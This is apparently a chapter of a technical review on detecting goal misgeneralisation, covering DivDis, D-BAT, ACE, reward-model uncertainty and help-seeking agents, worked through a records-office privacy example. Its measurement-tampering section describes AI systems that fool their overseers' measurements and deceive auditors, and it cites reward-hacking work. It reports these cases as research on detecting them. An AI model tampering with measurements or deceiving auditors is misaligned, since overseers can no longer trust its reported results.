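The method that Lee and colleagues propose, DivDis, trains one network to hold several candidate meanings at once. A shared body turns each document into numbers, and several "heads", small final layers, each turn those numbers into an answer. Training uses the old labelled documents together with a set of new documents that nobody has labelled. It minimises

L = Σ error(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σ mismatch(fᵢ),

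where fᵢ is the i-th head and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The error term covers the labelled documents, so every head has to fit the training data. The mismatch term compares each head's overall share of "private" answers on the new documents with an expected share, which stops a head from simply calling all of them private.

The middle term does the real work. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled documents, a measure of how much one answer reveals about the other:

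I = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

summed over every pair of answers a and b. Suppose the office collects 100 new documents, 25 of each combination of marked or unmarked with health record or menu. If both heads have learned "marked", their answers always match and the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If one head has learned "marked" and the other "about health", each answer reveals nothing about the other and the mutual information is 0. Training therefore pushes the heads towards different features.

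If the penalty were only on agreement, a head could avoid it without learning a second feature by using the mark on the old documents and reversing its answers on the new ones. Penalizing mutual information prevents this, because an answer that is always the opposite of another is as predictable from it as one that is always the same, so the score is again 0.69.

To choose a head after training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled documents by how much the heads' predictions differ, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. In the office example, marked menus and unmarked health records would be at the top. A clerk who labels one unmarked health record "private" rules out the "marked" reading. A single label was also enough to choose the head on the digit-and-vehicle task.

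Instead of using labels, a person can choose a head by checking which part of an image its prediction depends on. Lee and colleagues also used a tool that highlights this part, and it showed that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph of the vehicle. A person who knows that the vehicle is what matters can pick the right head from one training image.

With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble. With only 4 labelled examples from the new distribution, it outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. That comparison somewhat favours DivDis, because its training also requires unlabelled images from the new distribution.

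For a detector, the ranking matters more than the final choice. The detector can score a new document by the distance between the heads' predictions, and a high score means the training labels do not determine the answer.

### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another. The first trains in the ordinary way and usually ends up with the simplest rule. The second must fit the same labels while paying a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled new data. For each unlabelled document the penalty is

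A = −log [ p₁(private) · p₂(not private) + p₁(not private) · p₂(private) ].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both are 90% sure that a document is private, this probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model is instead 90% sure that the document is not private, the probability rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

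Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate the effect with an African crowned crane and a porcupine. Suppose the first model recognises the crane by a simple visual feature that the porcupine shares, so it labels the porcupine a crane. To disagree about the porcupine, the second model has to find a feature that only the crane has, such as its beak or red throat pouch.

The penalty has a worst-case justification. If at least one rule that fits the old data is also right on the new data, the first model's error on the new data cannot exceed its disagreement with the fitting rule that differs from it most. Nobody knows which fitting rule is right, so D-BAT searches for the most different one. If the search succeeds, the disagreement between the two models is a rough upper limit on how wrong the first one can be. Strong disagreement is a sign that the first model may be wrong, while weak disagreement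 after a thorough search is some evidence that the ambiguity in the training data doesn't matter for these documents.

### The mix of old and new cases

DivDis and D-BAT both depend on the mix rate, which is the share of the unlabelled data where the rival rules conflict. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, worked out its effect in a simple case. Points lie in a square, and the true rule separates left from right while a misleading rule separates top from bottom. The training points come only from the upper left and lower right quarters, where the two rules agree, and the first model learns the misleading rule.

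If the true and misleading rules conflict on every unlabelled point (a mix rate of 100%), D-BAT's second model recovers the true rule, but DivDis's does not. The DivDis loss favours a second rule that is independent of the first, which means agreeing with it on half the unlabelled points, so the model learns a diagonal boundary between the true rule and the misleading one. If the rules conflict on half the points, DivDis recovers the true rule, and D-BAT's second model becomes the exact reverse of its first. At mix rates between these two, both methods give intermediate results.

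The same pattern appeared with the images of digits and vehicles. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix moved away from the one that suited the method. Changing the weight on the disagreement term or adding more hypotheses did not restore the lost accuracy.

Neither condition holds in the records office. Case C makes up 70 of 10,000 documents, a mix rate of 0.7%. Even at a mix rate of 10%, with 45 marked health records, 45 unmarked menus and 5 documents of each mismatched kind, the mutual information between "marked" and "about health" is 0.37. DivDis would therefore penalise the correct pair of rules and could lower its loss by finding a worse pair.

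### ACE

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) try to remove this dependence in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Like DivDis, their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), trains several heads that all fit the labelled data, but it pushes them to disagree only on the cases where they already disagree most. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, partly funded the study, and a patent is pending.

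The builder first sets a lower bound on the mix rate. Suppose the bound is 50% and training proceeds in batches of 64 unlabelled documents. In each batch the algorithm finds the 16 documents that seem likeliest to be "not private" for head 1 and "private" for head 2, and the 16 likeliest to be the reverse. It then treats those answers as if they were labels. For a document x in the first group, the loss is

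−log p₁(not private | x) − log p₂(private | x),

and for the other group the roles are swapped. The remaining 32 documents contribute nothing, so the heads remain free to agree about them. Small accidental differences between the heads grow into confident ones. In practice the bound starts at zero and rises gradually, so that early training does not force disagreements that aren't there.

Daniels and colleagues prove when each loss can reach its minimum at the correct set of rules:

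| Method | What lowers the loss on unlabelled data | Mix rate at which the correct rules minimise it |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | statistically independent answers | one exact value, 50% if both answers are equally common |
| D-BAT | disagreement on every case | 100% |
| ACE | confident disagreement on the most contested cases | any value at or above the chosen bound |

This condition is necessary but weak. Ordinary training also meets it, because the correct rules, along with many others, minimize even a loss that ignores disagreement.

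The experimental results are consistent with the proofs. On six image, text and toy datasets in which two concepts coincided perfectly in training, the researchers varied the mix rate from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, while ACE with a bound of 50% did best at rates of 50% and above and poorly below that. The builder therefore still has to know something about the mix, though a lower bound is easier to guess than an exact value. The researchers also tried to infer the bound by raising it until the loss on held-out data rose markedly. This worked well on artificial datasets and moderately well on realistic ones, but they used the true answers to help pick the cut-off.

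They also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds data, where a few training pictures show birds in the wrong place. Both heads matter here because, if one tracks the bird and the other the background, their disagreement identifies those pictures.

| Method | Bird correct | Background correct | Worst group, bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
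| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

DivDis and the better version of ACE recognise birds almost equally well, but they differ considerably as detectors. Whenever both heads are right, their agreement or disagreement is right too. Subtracting both heads' error rates from 100% shows that this happens on at least 83% of pictures for ACE and at least 64% for DivDis. Published comparisons mostly report the best head's accuracy, but a builder who wants an alarm also needs to know how accurate the other head is. Even with ACE's figure, false alarms could far outnumber real ones in an office where conflicts are as rare as in case C.

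### Measurement tampering

One test of these methods measures detection directly. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI system whose overseers cannot observe the outcome they want and rely on several measurements of it. If the system learns to interfere with the measurements, they can all be positive even when the outcome didn't happen. The measurements and the outcome then no longer match, just as the mark and the health content no longer match in case C.

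In the simplest of their four datasets, each example is a short computer program that creates a vault containing a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" then each take a few actions on the vault. Finally, the program measures the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed list of contents includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always come out positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. If the diamond is still there, the example is a real positive.

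The training data have two parts. The trusted part has 5,000 programs built from simple actions, and their measurements always match the truth. The untrusted part has 20,000 programs with more complicated actions, and the detector's builder sees the measurements but not the truth. The benchmark score is the AUC for telling real positives from fake ones. The other datasets contain stories about an AI system that has a profit target and may deceive its auditor, texts edited according to conditional instructions, and program functions that pass their tests without being correct.

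The strongest method in the original study uses failed attempts at tampering to detect successful ones. When some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably gone wrong, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity to tell these inconsistent examples from trusted ones. The classifier often also recognised successful tampering. No method helped much on the program functions, where even predicting the measurements was hard.

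Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to the vault programs and the stories. They gave it the labelled trusted examples and the text of the untrusted ones, but withheld the untrusted measurements. When tampering makes the measurements disagree with the real outcome, the measurements are almost always positive and the diamond is missing. ACE could therefore pick the head that predicts "no" in contested cases as the one that tracks the real outcome, without further labels. The classifier trained on botched tampering scored 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of that classifier on the vault programs. On the stories, it fell short of the classifier but clearly beat two simple baselines. DivDis scored lower than ACE on both the programs and the stories.

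ACE did not need to learn from failed tampering attempts, which is encouraging because a sufficiently capable system might never produce one. But the test conditions were favourable. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, which matches the 10% bound the researchers chose. They did not test ACE on the two datasets where other methods had struggled most. The tampering was also written into the examples by hand or by prompting a language model, so no system in these tests had learned to tamper through training.

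### An ACE agent in CoinRun

An earlier version of ACE dealt with goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained a standard agent, which learned to run to the right-hand end, as in the original experiment. The ACE agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved the first 50 time steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

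In one version, a person saw two images, one that scored highly under each candidate reward function, and picked the one that showed the intended goal. This amounts to one bit of feedback. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on the chosen reward function. A "prudent" version got no feedback and maximised the average of the two candidates. All agents then played 50,000 new levels.

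| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE agent, no feedback | 65.4% |
| ACE agent, one bit of feedback | 71.7% |

The agent that always moves right often gets the coin because it runs into it on the way. Compared with that baseline, the standard agent gains 3.6 points and the ACE agent gains 16.2. In recorded levels, the ACE agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent had passed. The prudent agent's result is more interesting for deployment because it shows that an agent can hedge between two goals while it waits for an answer. But hedging worked here because the agent could both get the coin and reach the wall, whereas an assistant deciding whether to send a medical record must either send it or not.

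The paper's subtitle calls goal misgeneralisation solved in this game, which is generous given that the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not include an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to tell whether the misses came from a poor reward function or from poor play. The exploration also began with levels that already separated the coin from the wall.

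### Dependence on the underlying model

ACE addresses the sensitivity to the mix that Benoit and colleagues found. They also tested how the model that the heads are built on affects the results, running DivDis and D-BAT with a range of network designs and methods of pretraining, the general training a network gets before it learns the task. Using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached 49.4% with the second-best model, while Lee and colleagues had reported 82.4%.

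No model was best on both main datasets, and the network that scored highest on ImageNet, a standard test of general image recognition, did badly in every case. The best model also depended on which unlabelled images were used. With one set, D-BAT reached 89% accuracy using a simple network and 57% using a more elaborate one. With another set, and the same training images, the simple network reached 55% and the elaborate one 77%.

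Looking for more candidates did not help either. Going from two hypotheses to five left D-BAT's worst-group accuracy at 57.1% and DivDis's at around 50%. With 64 heads, DivDis got worse. This is disappointing because, for a concept like "private", one would want a list of many candidate meanings. Benoit and colleagues did not study ACE, but ACE's experiments always used two heads and used a single network design for all the photographic datasets, so there is little reason to assume that it escapes these problems.

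These results are not evidence that disagreement detectors will improve automatically as models become more capable. A better model may represent the feature that matters, which a second head needs, but it also represents many other features that the head could use to disagree.

### Finding unlabelled examples of the new situation

All three methods learn from unlabelled examples in which the rival rules conflict. Without such examples, nothing in the data separates the heads, and Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy drops to chance as the mix rate approaches zero. The office would therefore have to collect some marked menus and unmarked health records, though it need not recognise them, before it could train an alarm for case C. By then, it might already have sent out the first such document.

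Rare conflicts cause trouble even after they have appeared. At a mix rate of 0.7%, only about one in three batches of 64 documents would contain a case C. One version of ACE rounds the number of contested documents per batch up to at least one, so it would also force a disagreement in the batches that contain none.

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads forced to disagree can do so over unrelated features, provided they still fit the labelled data. In the office, one head could learn "marked" and the other "marked and in a familiar language". Both fit every training document, and they conflict on all 500 documents in case B. Since case B is seven times as common as case C, this may be the easiest way to lower the loss. The detector would then raise the same false alarms as a novelty detector.

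A builder can find more useful examples by using metadata, such as the region where a photograph was taken. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues average the model's uncertainty over all the pictures from each source and request labels from the sources with the highest averages. A single misleading picture then matters less, and a source with an unusual combination of birds and backgrounds can stand out even if the model is confidently wrong about some of its pictures. Their method improved accuracy on the worst-performing group. An office could do the same with departments or scanners, though two departments may well file in the same way, in which case the metadata wouldn't help.

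Designers who have a simulator can generate the missing situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its reward falls far short of the best possible. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is not by the wall, so training uses those levels more often. In small grid worlds, this made agents less likely to pursue the wrong goal, though it did not always find the ideal policy. The method also needs a reward function that is already correct in the new levels, and although a game has one, nobody has written one for privacy.

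### When the right meaning is not among the candidates

Choosing a head works only if one of the heads is right, and Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone doesn't guarantee this. For n new cases, there can be 2n − 1 rules that all fit the training data, with any two agreeing on at most half the new cases and none doing better than chance. For 100 new documents, that is 199 rules. When DivDis and D-BAT succeed, it is because the network's inductive biases make the second rule it finds a sensible one. Daniels and colleagues hope that human concepts correspond to natural clusters in a network's representation, with boundaries in the gaps between clusters, and they designed ACE to favour such boundaries.

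A detector can still work when some of its candidate meanings are wrong. Suppose the two heads in the office have learned "marked and about health" and "marked or about health". They disagree on exactly the documents in case C, so the alarm works as well as it would with the original pair. But neither head is the right one to select. The first gets the marked menu right and the unmarked health record wrong, and the second does the reverse. If a clerk labels one of each, both heads score 50%, which is a sign that the right meaning is missing. A system that just keeps the best head would miss this sign and might choose a head because of one lucky label.

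Agreement between wrong candidates is more dangerous because it triggers no warning. In case D, every rule based only on the shopping file gives the result "not private". Only a candidate that accounts for what the assistant can infer would disagree.

Labels can also fail to separate two candidate rules. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a dataset of code snippets that a human engineer has judged correct or incorrect. "Correct" and "looks correct to this engineer" both fit the data, and every further label from the same engineer will match the second rule wherever the two conflict. Even if the heads disagree in the right places, the engineer's answer would then select the wrong head.

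A written description of the task can add information that examples lack. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trains a language model on arithmetic examples that fit several rules and adds a sentence or two of guidance as an extra training signal. This helps the model learn the intended rule. The office could tell its assistant that a mark is only a clue. That would settle case C, but not case D, where the people writing the description may not know the answer either.

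## Using the uncertainty of reward models and policies as a warning

Unlike disagreement detectors, uncertainty estimates don't require unlabelled examples from the new situation, because a builder can compute them from the trained system itself at the moment of decision. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model agents that already use such estimates to decide when to abstain, ask a question or call a tool. However, a system can be uncertain about many things besides what a concept means, and it can also apply the wrong meaning with great confidence.

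### Lack of knowledge and noise

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as when two clerks label the same document differently, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

To separate the two, researchers often compare the answers of an ensemble. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, uses the standard formula:

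epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty. Suppose two networks estimate the probability that a document is private, one at 95% and the other at 5%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 bits count as epistemic uncertainty. If both networks give 50%, the average is the same, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0 and the whole bit counts as noise.

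### Estimating the uncertainty of a reward model

A reward model scores answers or actions. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers, each labeled with the one a person preferred. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a difference in scores into a probability.

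An ordinary reward model outputs only a score r. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, covers models that also output an uncertainty u. The builder treats every score in the interval r ± βu as plausible, and can be more cautious by choosing a larger β, which widens the interval.

The most common method trains an ensemble of reward models, or of small heads on top of one language model, and takes the standard deviation of their scores as u. Monte Carlo dropout requires less compute. It uses one network, scores the answer many times with some units randomly switched off each time, and takes the standard deviation of those scores as u.

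A Bayesian last layer works differently. It keeps the language model fixed and computes the score as a weighted sum, θᵀz, of the numbers z in the model's internal representation. It then works out how far the training comparisons pin down the weights θ. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty is

u(z) = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

H is a matrix, not the entropy. The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ represent the preferred and rejected answers, and λ sets how strongly the builder assumes in advance that the weights are small. The formula for u is close to that for the Mahalanobis distance. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every pair leaves H unchanged, so u depends on which answers people compared, not on which they preferred.

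For the records assistant, let z be a pair of 0/1 values for whether a document is marked confidential and whether it has health content. The training set has 100 comparisons between a marked health record, (1, 1), and an ordinary menu, (0, 0). With λ = 1, another marked health record has an uncertainty of 0.10, while a marked menu, (1, 0), and an unmarked health record, (0, 1), each have an uncertainty of 0.71. The method flags case C because the comparisons determine the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately.

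As with the Mahalanobis distance, the warning disappears if the representation keeps only the mark. The uncertainty then falls to 0.10 for the marked menu and to 0 for the unmarked health record.

### Three scores that agree and are wrong

An ensemble can also miss case C when its members have all learned the same rule. For example, three reward models might score sending a document outside the office, with positive scores favouring sending.

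| Document | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B: marked health record in an unfamiliar language | −3.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | withhold |
| Case C: unmarked health record | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | withhold |

All three models rely on the mark, so they agree almost exactly about the unmarked health record and are all wrong. An alarm set at a standard deviation of 1 would miss that record, which they would send out, but would go off for the record in the unfamiliar language, which every model would correctly withhold.

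The expected squared error of a trained model is the sum of noise, variance and the square of the bias. Variance measures how much the scores scatter from one training run to the next, and bias is the distance between their average and the correct score. If the correct score for the unmarked health record is −2, the bias is 4.1. The scatter of 0.1 across the ensemble gives no information about this bias.

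Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that the popular estimates of epistemic uncertainty are all incomplete for this reason. They trained an ensemble on data from a curve with one stretch that was hard to learn. Regularization, which favours simpler functions during training, made the networks systematically miss the curve there. The estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low in that stretch, and the method attributed the error to noise, although the data there contained almost none.

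*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that such estimates can still be trustworthy locally if they satisfy a condition called epistemic calibration. But it also proves that under this condition the spread of the predictions cannot encode bias, so it does not address the problem in case C.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges, which can confidently agree on the wrong ranking if they all reward the same spurious feature. Training an agent against such an ensemble can make this worse by moving it towards cases where the scores are unreliable. Disagreement can also be meaningless, because reward models may use different scales. Adding 10 to every score of one model changes none of its preferences but greatly increases the ensemble's standard deviation. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* are therefore trained with a penalty that keeps scores centred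 on zero.

Some safety methods nevertheless depend on a link between uncertainty and error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts actions when value estimates or human annotators disagree, and explicitly assumes that some function of the uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. In the office example, that function would have to allow an error of 4.1 at a standard deviation of 0.1, and a bound that loose would be useless for ordinary documents too.

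### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* compares four methods under the same procedure: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify the whole language model), dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets, with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

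They counted a prediction as confident if the intervals around the two answers' scores did not overlap. Their ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones, such as the decision to send the unmarked health record.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been fine-tuned for reward modelling, on about 26 million preference pairs. This fits the two-feature example, where the estimate works only if the representation contains the relevant features. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose language models and could probably have done better.

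Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, the rate of confident wrong predictions fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct ones rose.

Kirsch found a related effect in image classifiers. As the networks became wider, members of an ensemble disagreed less, although their accuracy hardly changed. He suggests that a wide network already averages over many smaller networks, so two wide networks give similar answers for the same reason that two large samples have similar averages. In his test with handwritten digits, disagreement still separated digits from pictures of clothing, slightly better in wider networks than in narrower ones. A larger model may therefore rank cases by uncertainty as well as before while giving smaller uncertainty values. An office that keeps its old threshold after upgrading to a larger model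 could stop getting alarms just because the values are smaller.

*RewardUQ* did not test whether its estimates help when a reward model is used to train an agent. Its results also come from RewardBench, whose comparisons have a settled right answer. They show how well uncertainty separates correct from incorrect scores on such questions, but not whether it can detect a splintered concept.

### An agent that could ask for help

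CoinRun allows a more direct test because the way the agent's learned goal fails there is already known. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) repeated the original experiment but let the agent ask an expert for help on the levels where the coin had moved. The expert, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose the first agent's action for one step each time it was asked.

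An agent that asks at every step will do well, so the researchers compared methods with each asking at the same share of steps. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

Five of the triggers used the agent's action distribution. At every step the policy gives each possible action a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. It then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. Depending on the trigger, the agent asked for help when

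- the probability of the likeliest action was low,
- the highest logit was low,
- the probability of the action it had drawn was low,
- the logit of the action it had drawn was low, or
- the entropy of the whole distribution was high.

With four possible moves, for example, the entropy is 2 bits if all are equally likely and only 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.

The researchers set the thresholds from the training levels. For example, one threshold was the 20th percentile of the highest probabilities recorded there, so the agent would have asked on 20% of training steps. On the new levels, it also asked on nearly 20% of steps, and the rates matched at other percentiles too. By these measures, the policy was about as uncertain overall with the coin in the wrong place as with it in its usual place.

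All five triggers helped the agent collect more coins than it did alone, even when it asked rarely, and they did not differ significantly. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have registered that the level was not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended at the wall, so the policy had little experience of what to do there. Either way, the agent asked too late, like a records assistant that asks about a health record after sending it.

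The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector. It trains a network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere, and scores each new observation by its distance from the centre. It did only slightly better than the action-based triggers when applied to the raw game images, perhaps because the coin occupies so few pixels. It did clearly better on the agent's internal representation.

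An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, significantly outperformed the action-based triggers and roughly matched the anomaly detector. This is probably because random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert often takes over before the agent has passed the coin. The detector that used the internal representation also asked throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the action-based triggers may therefore have had nothing to do with detecting the change.

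Every detector should be compared with random asking, though random asking is a weaker baseline in some settings. In CoinRun, one early correction can change the rest of the level, whereas in the records office, asking about one document doesn't help with the next. If the staff checked 525 of the month's 10,000 documents at random, they would find about five of the 100 breakdowns, while the novelty detector in the earlier example found 30 with the same number of alarms.

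### What the agent's internal state left out

To see how much room there was for improvement, Trinh and colleagues trained two upper-bound policies directly on the test levels, which a builder could not do before deployment. At each step, these policies chose between the agent's action and the expert's. One received the raw image and the other the agent's internal representation. Both did far better than any other method, and even better than the expert playing alone.

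However, the two policies asked for help in different places. The policy with the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy with the internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where many coins lay, so leaving those jumps to the expert was a good way to collect coins without information about their location.

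The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. This inference is indirect, since a policy can ignore information it receives, but it agrees with the finding of Langosco's group that the critic's estimates hardly changed when a coin was present. If the representation omits the coin, the coin cannot prompt the agent to ask, whatever threshold is set on a signal computed from that representation. The ledge strategy also shows that an agent can collect many more coins without detecting anything wrong with its goal, so reward is a poor measure of how well a detector works.

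*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. No method was best in more than three of them, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Triggers based on the action distribution significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. In 15 environments, upper-bound policies did better with raw observations than with only the agent's internal state. The changes included larger mazes, harder game levels and blocks in new colours, so this is mostly evidence about whether an agent asks when it lacks the skill for a task, and less about an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

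### A robot that avoided uncertainty

In CoinRun, uncertainty only decided when to ask. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested what happens when it guides the agent's movements. A simulated robot has to cross an arena of 10 by 10 metres with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measures distances to its surroundings along 32 laser beams (lidar), but does not directly observe how the obstacles move. At every step, a planner draws 50 possible sequences of ten actions, uses a learned model to predict where each would lead, and selects the one with the lowest cost. Apart from a small charge for effort, the cost is

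C = distance to the goal + λ · risk.

Wang kept the model and the planner the same and varied only the risk term. The usual risk term is the model's uncertainty, meaning the disagreement among several predictions of the robot's next state. One alternative was a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps to predict whether the next step would end in a collision. A second used the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle, and a third used the predicted time until an obstacle came too close. The table gives the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision.

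| Risk term | λ = 0 (no penalty) | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Predictor trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty made collisions more common. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Once the lidar had picked up a moving obstacle, the model could predict its path fairly well, so uncertainty near it was low. Uncertainty was higher in open areas, so the penalty pushed the robot towards places that were predictable but unsafe, including narrow gaps between obstacles.

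The rise from 26% to 34% is less certain than it looks. Wang puts the margin of error for a single collision rate at up to seven points either way, and the reported significance test compares the uncertainty penalty with the trained predictor, not with no penalty. The difference between 34% and 14% is too large to be chance. The 1% figure is less informative for other problems, because a collision is defined by distance to an obstacle, which sensors can measure, while no sensor can measure how close an action is to violating someone's privacy.

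A more accurate model also did little to make the robot safer. In a separate experiment, Wang increased the training data from 25 to 400 episodes. Prediction error fell by a factor of 3.4, but the collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%.

A model's uncertainty can fall while its errors grow. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of learned model behind Dreamer, an agent that practises on imagined sequences. Starting from unfamiliar states, the researchers had the model imagine 50 steps of simulated movement. Disagreement among five predictors was high at first but quickly fell to its normal level, while the imagined body positions moved further from the true ones. The imagined sequences had drifted back to situations that were common in training, and the model also overestimated the rewards. An alarm that averages uncertainty over a whole plan could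 therefore miss the brief warning at the start.

### Checking a signal against outcomes

Wang proposes that builders test any warning signal against real outcomes before using it. The check has four steps:

1. On labelled cases kept out of training, calculate the correlation between the signal and the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, calculate the AUC instead.
2. Reject the signal if the correlation is below 0.3 or the AUC is below 0.65.
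3. If it passes, use the smallest penalty weight λ that meets the safety target.
4. Keep calculating the AUC as new outcomes arrive, and switch to a more direct measurement if it declines.

Model uncertainty would have failed this check in the navigation task, with a correlation of 0.108 and an AUC of 0.60. The collision predictor had an AUC of 0.97.

The check takes little work when a simulator records every collision, but much more in the records office. With 100 breakdowns among 10,000 documents, a random batch of 200 would contain about two, which is too few to estimate an AUC. Staff would have to label thousands of documents or seek out difficult ones, and case D might have no agreed label. An AUC of 0.65 is also a low standard when breakdowns are rare, and a predictor trained on past breakdowns may not recognise a new kind.

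Wang limits the result to settings where the agent observes only part of the situation and the cost changes abruptly at a boundary, as in a collision. Uncertainty penalties work more sensibly where the agent observes everything and costs change smoothly. Wang did not test whether penalising uncertainty causes more collisions for a robot that relies on camera images, and extends the principles to language models only by analogy.

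The records assistant seems to meet both conditions. It doesn't know what an outside recipient already knows or will do with a file, and sending one email can be enough to violate someone's privacy. The navigation result is therefore a reason for caution, though it isn't evidence about privacy itself.

### When uncertainty bears on a value concept

The assistant might predict perfectly that a customer's shopping history will reach an insurer and still have no sound basis for deciding whether this violates the customer's privacy. Uncertainty about what will happen matters to that decision only when the answer depends on a fact the assistant can't predict, such as whether the recipient will publish the file.

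Uncertainty about actions is an even less direct warning. A policy can have high entropy because several actions are equally good, or low entropy because it has thoroughly learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the agent's uncertainty can also peak long after the decision that mattered, at a place where it has no clear next action.

Uncertainty about reward at least concerns how good an action is. It can reveal a splintered concept when the training data don't settle how much each feature counts, the representation contains those features, and the uncertainty estimate covers the different ways of weighing them. The Bayesian last layer met these conditions in the two-feature example, but the three reward models that all relied on the mark did not. Ordinary ensembles will often fail in the same way because their members share a bias towards simple rules.

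Case D shows another gap. If the training data always label shopping files "not private", all the estimates may be confident. Now suppose the office asks many people about such files and they split evenly. With enough of these labels, every model in an ensemble will predict a probability close to 50%, and the epistemic uncertainty will approach zero. The entropy formula and the statistical model in *RewardUQ* then both classify the entire disagreement as noise.

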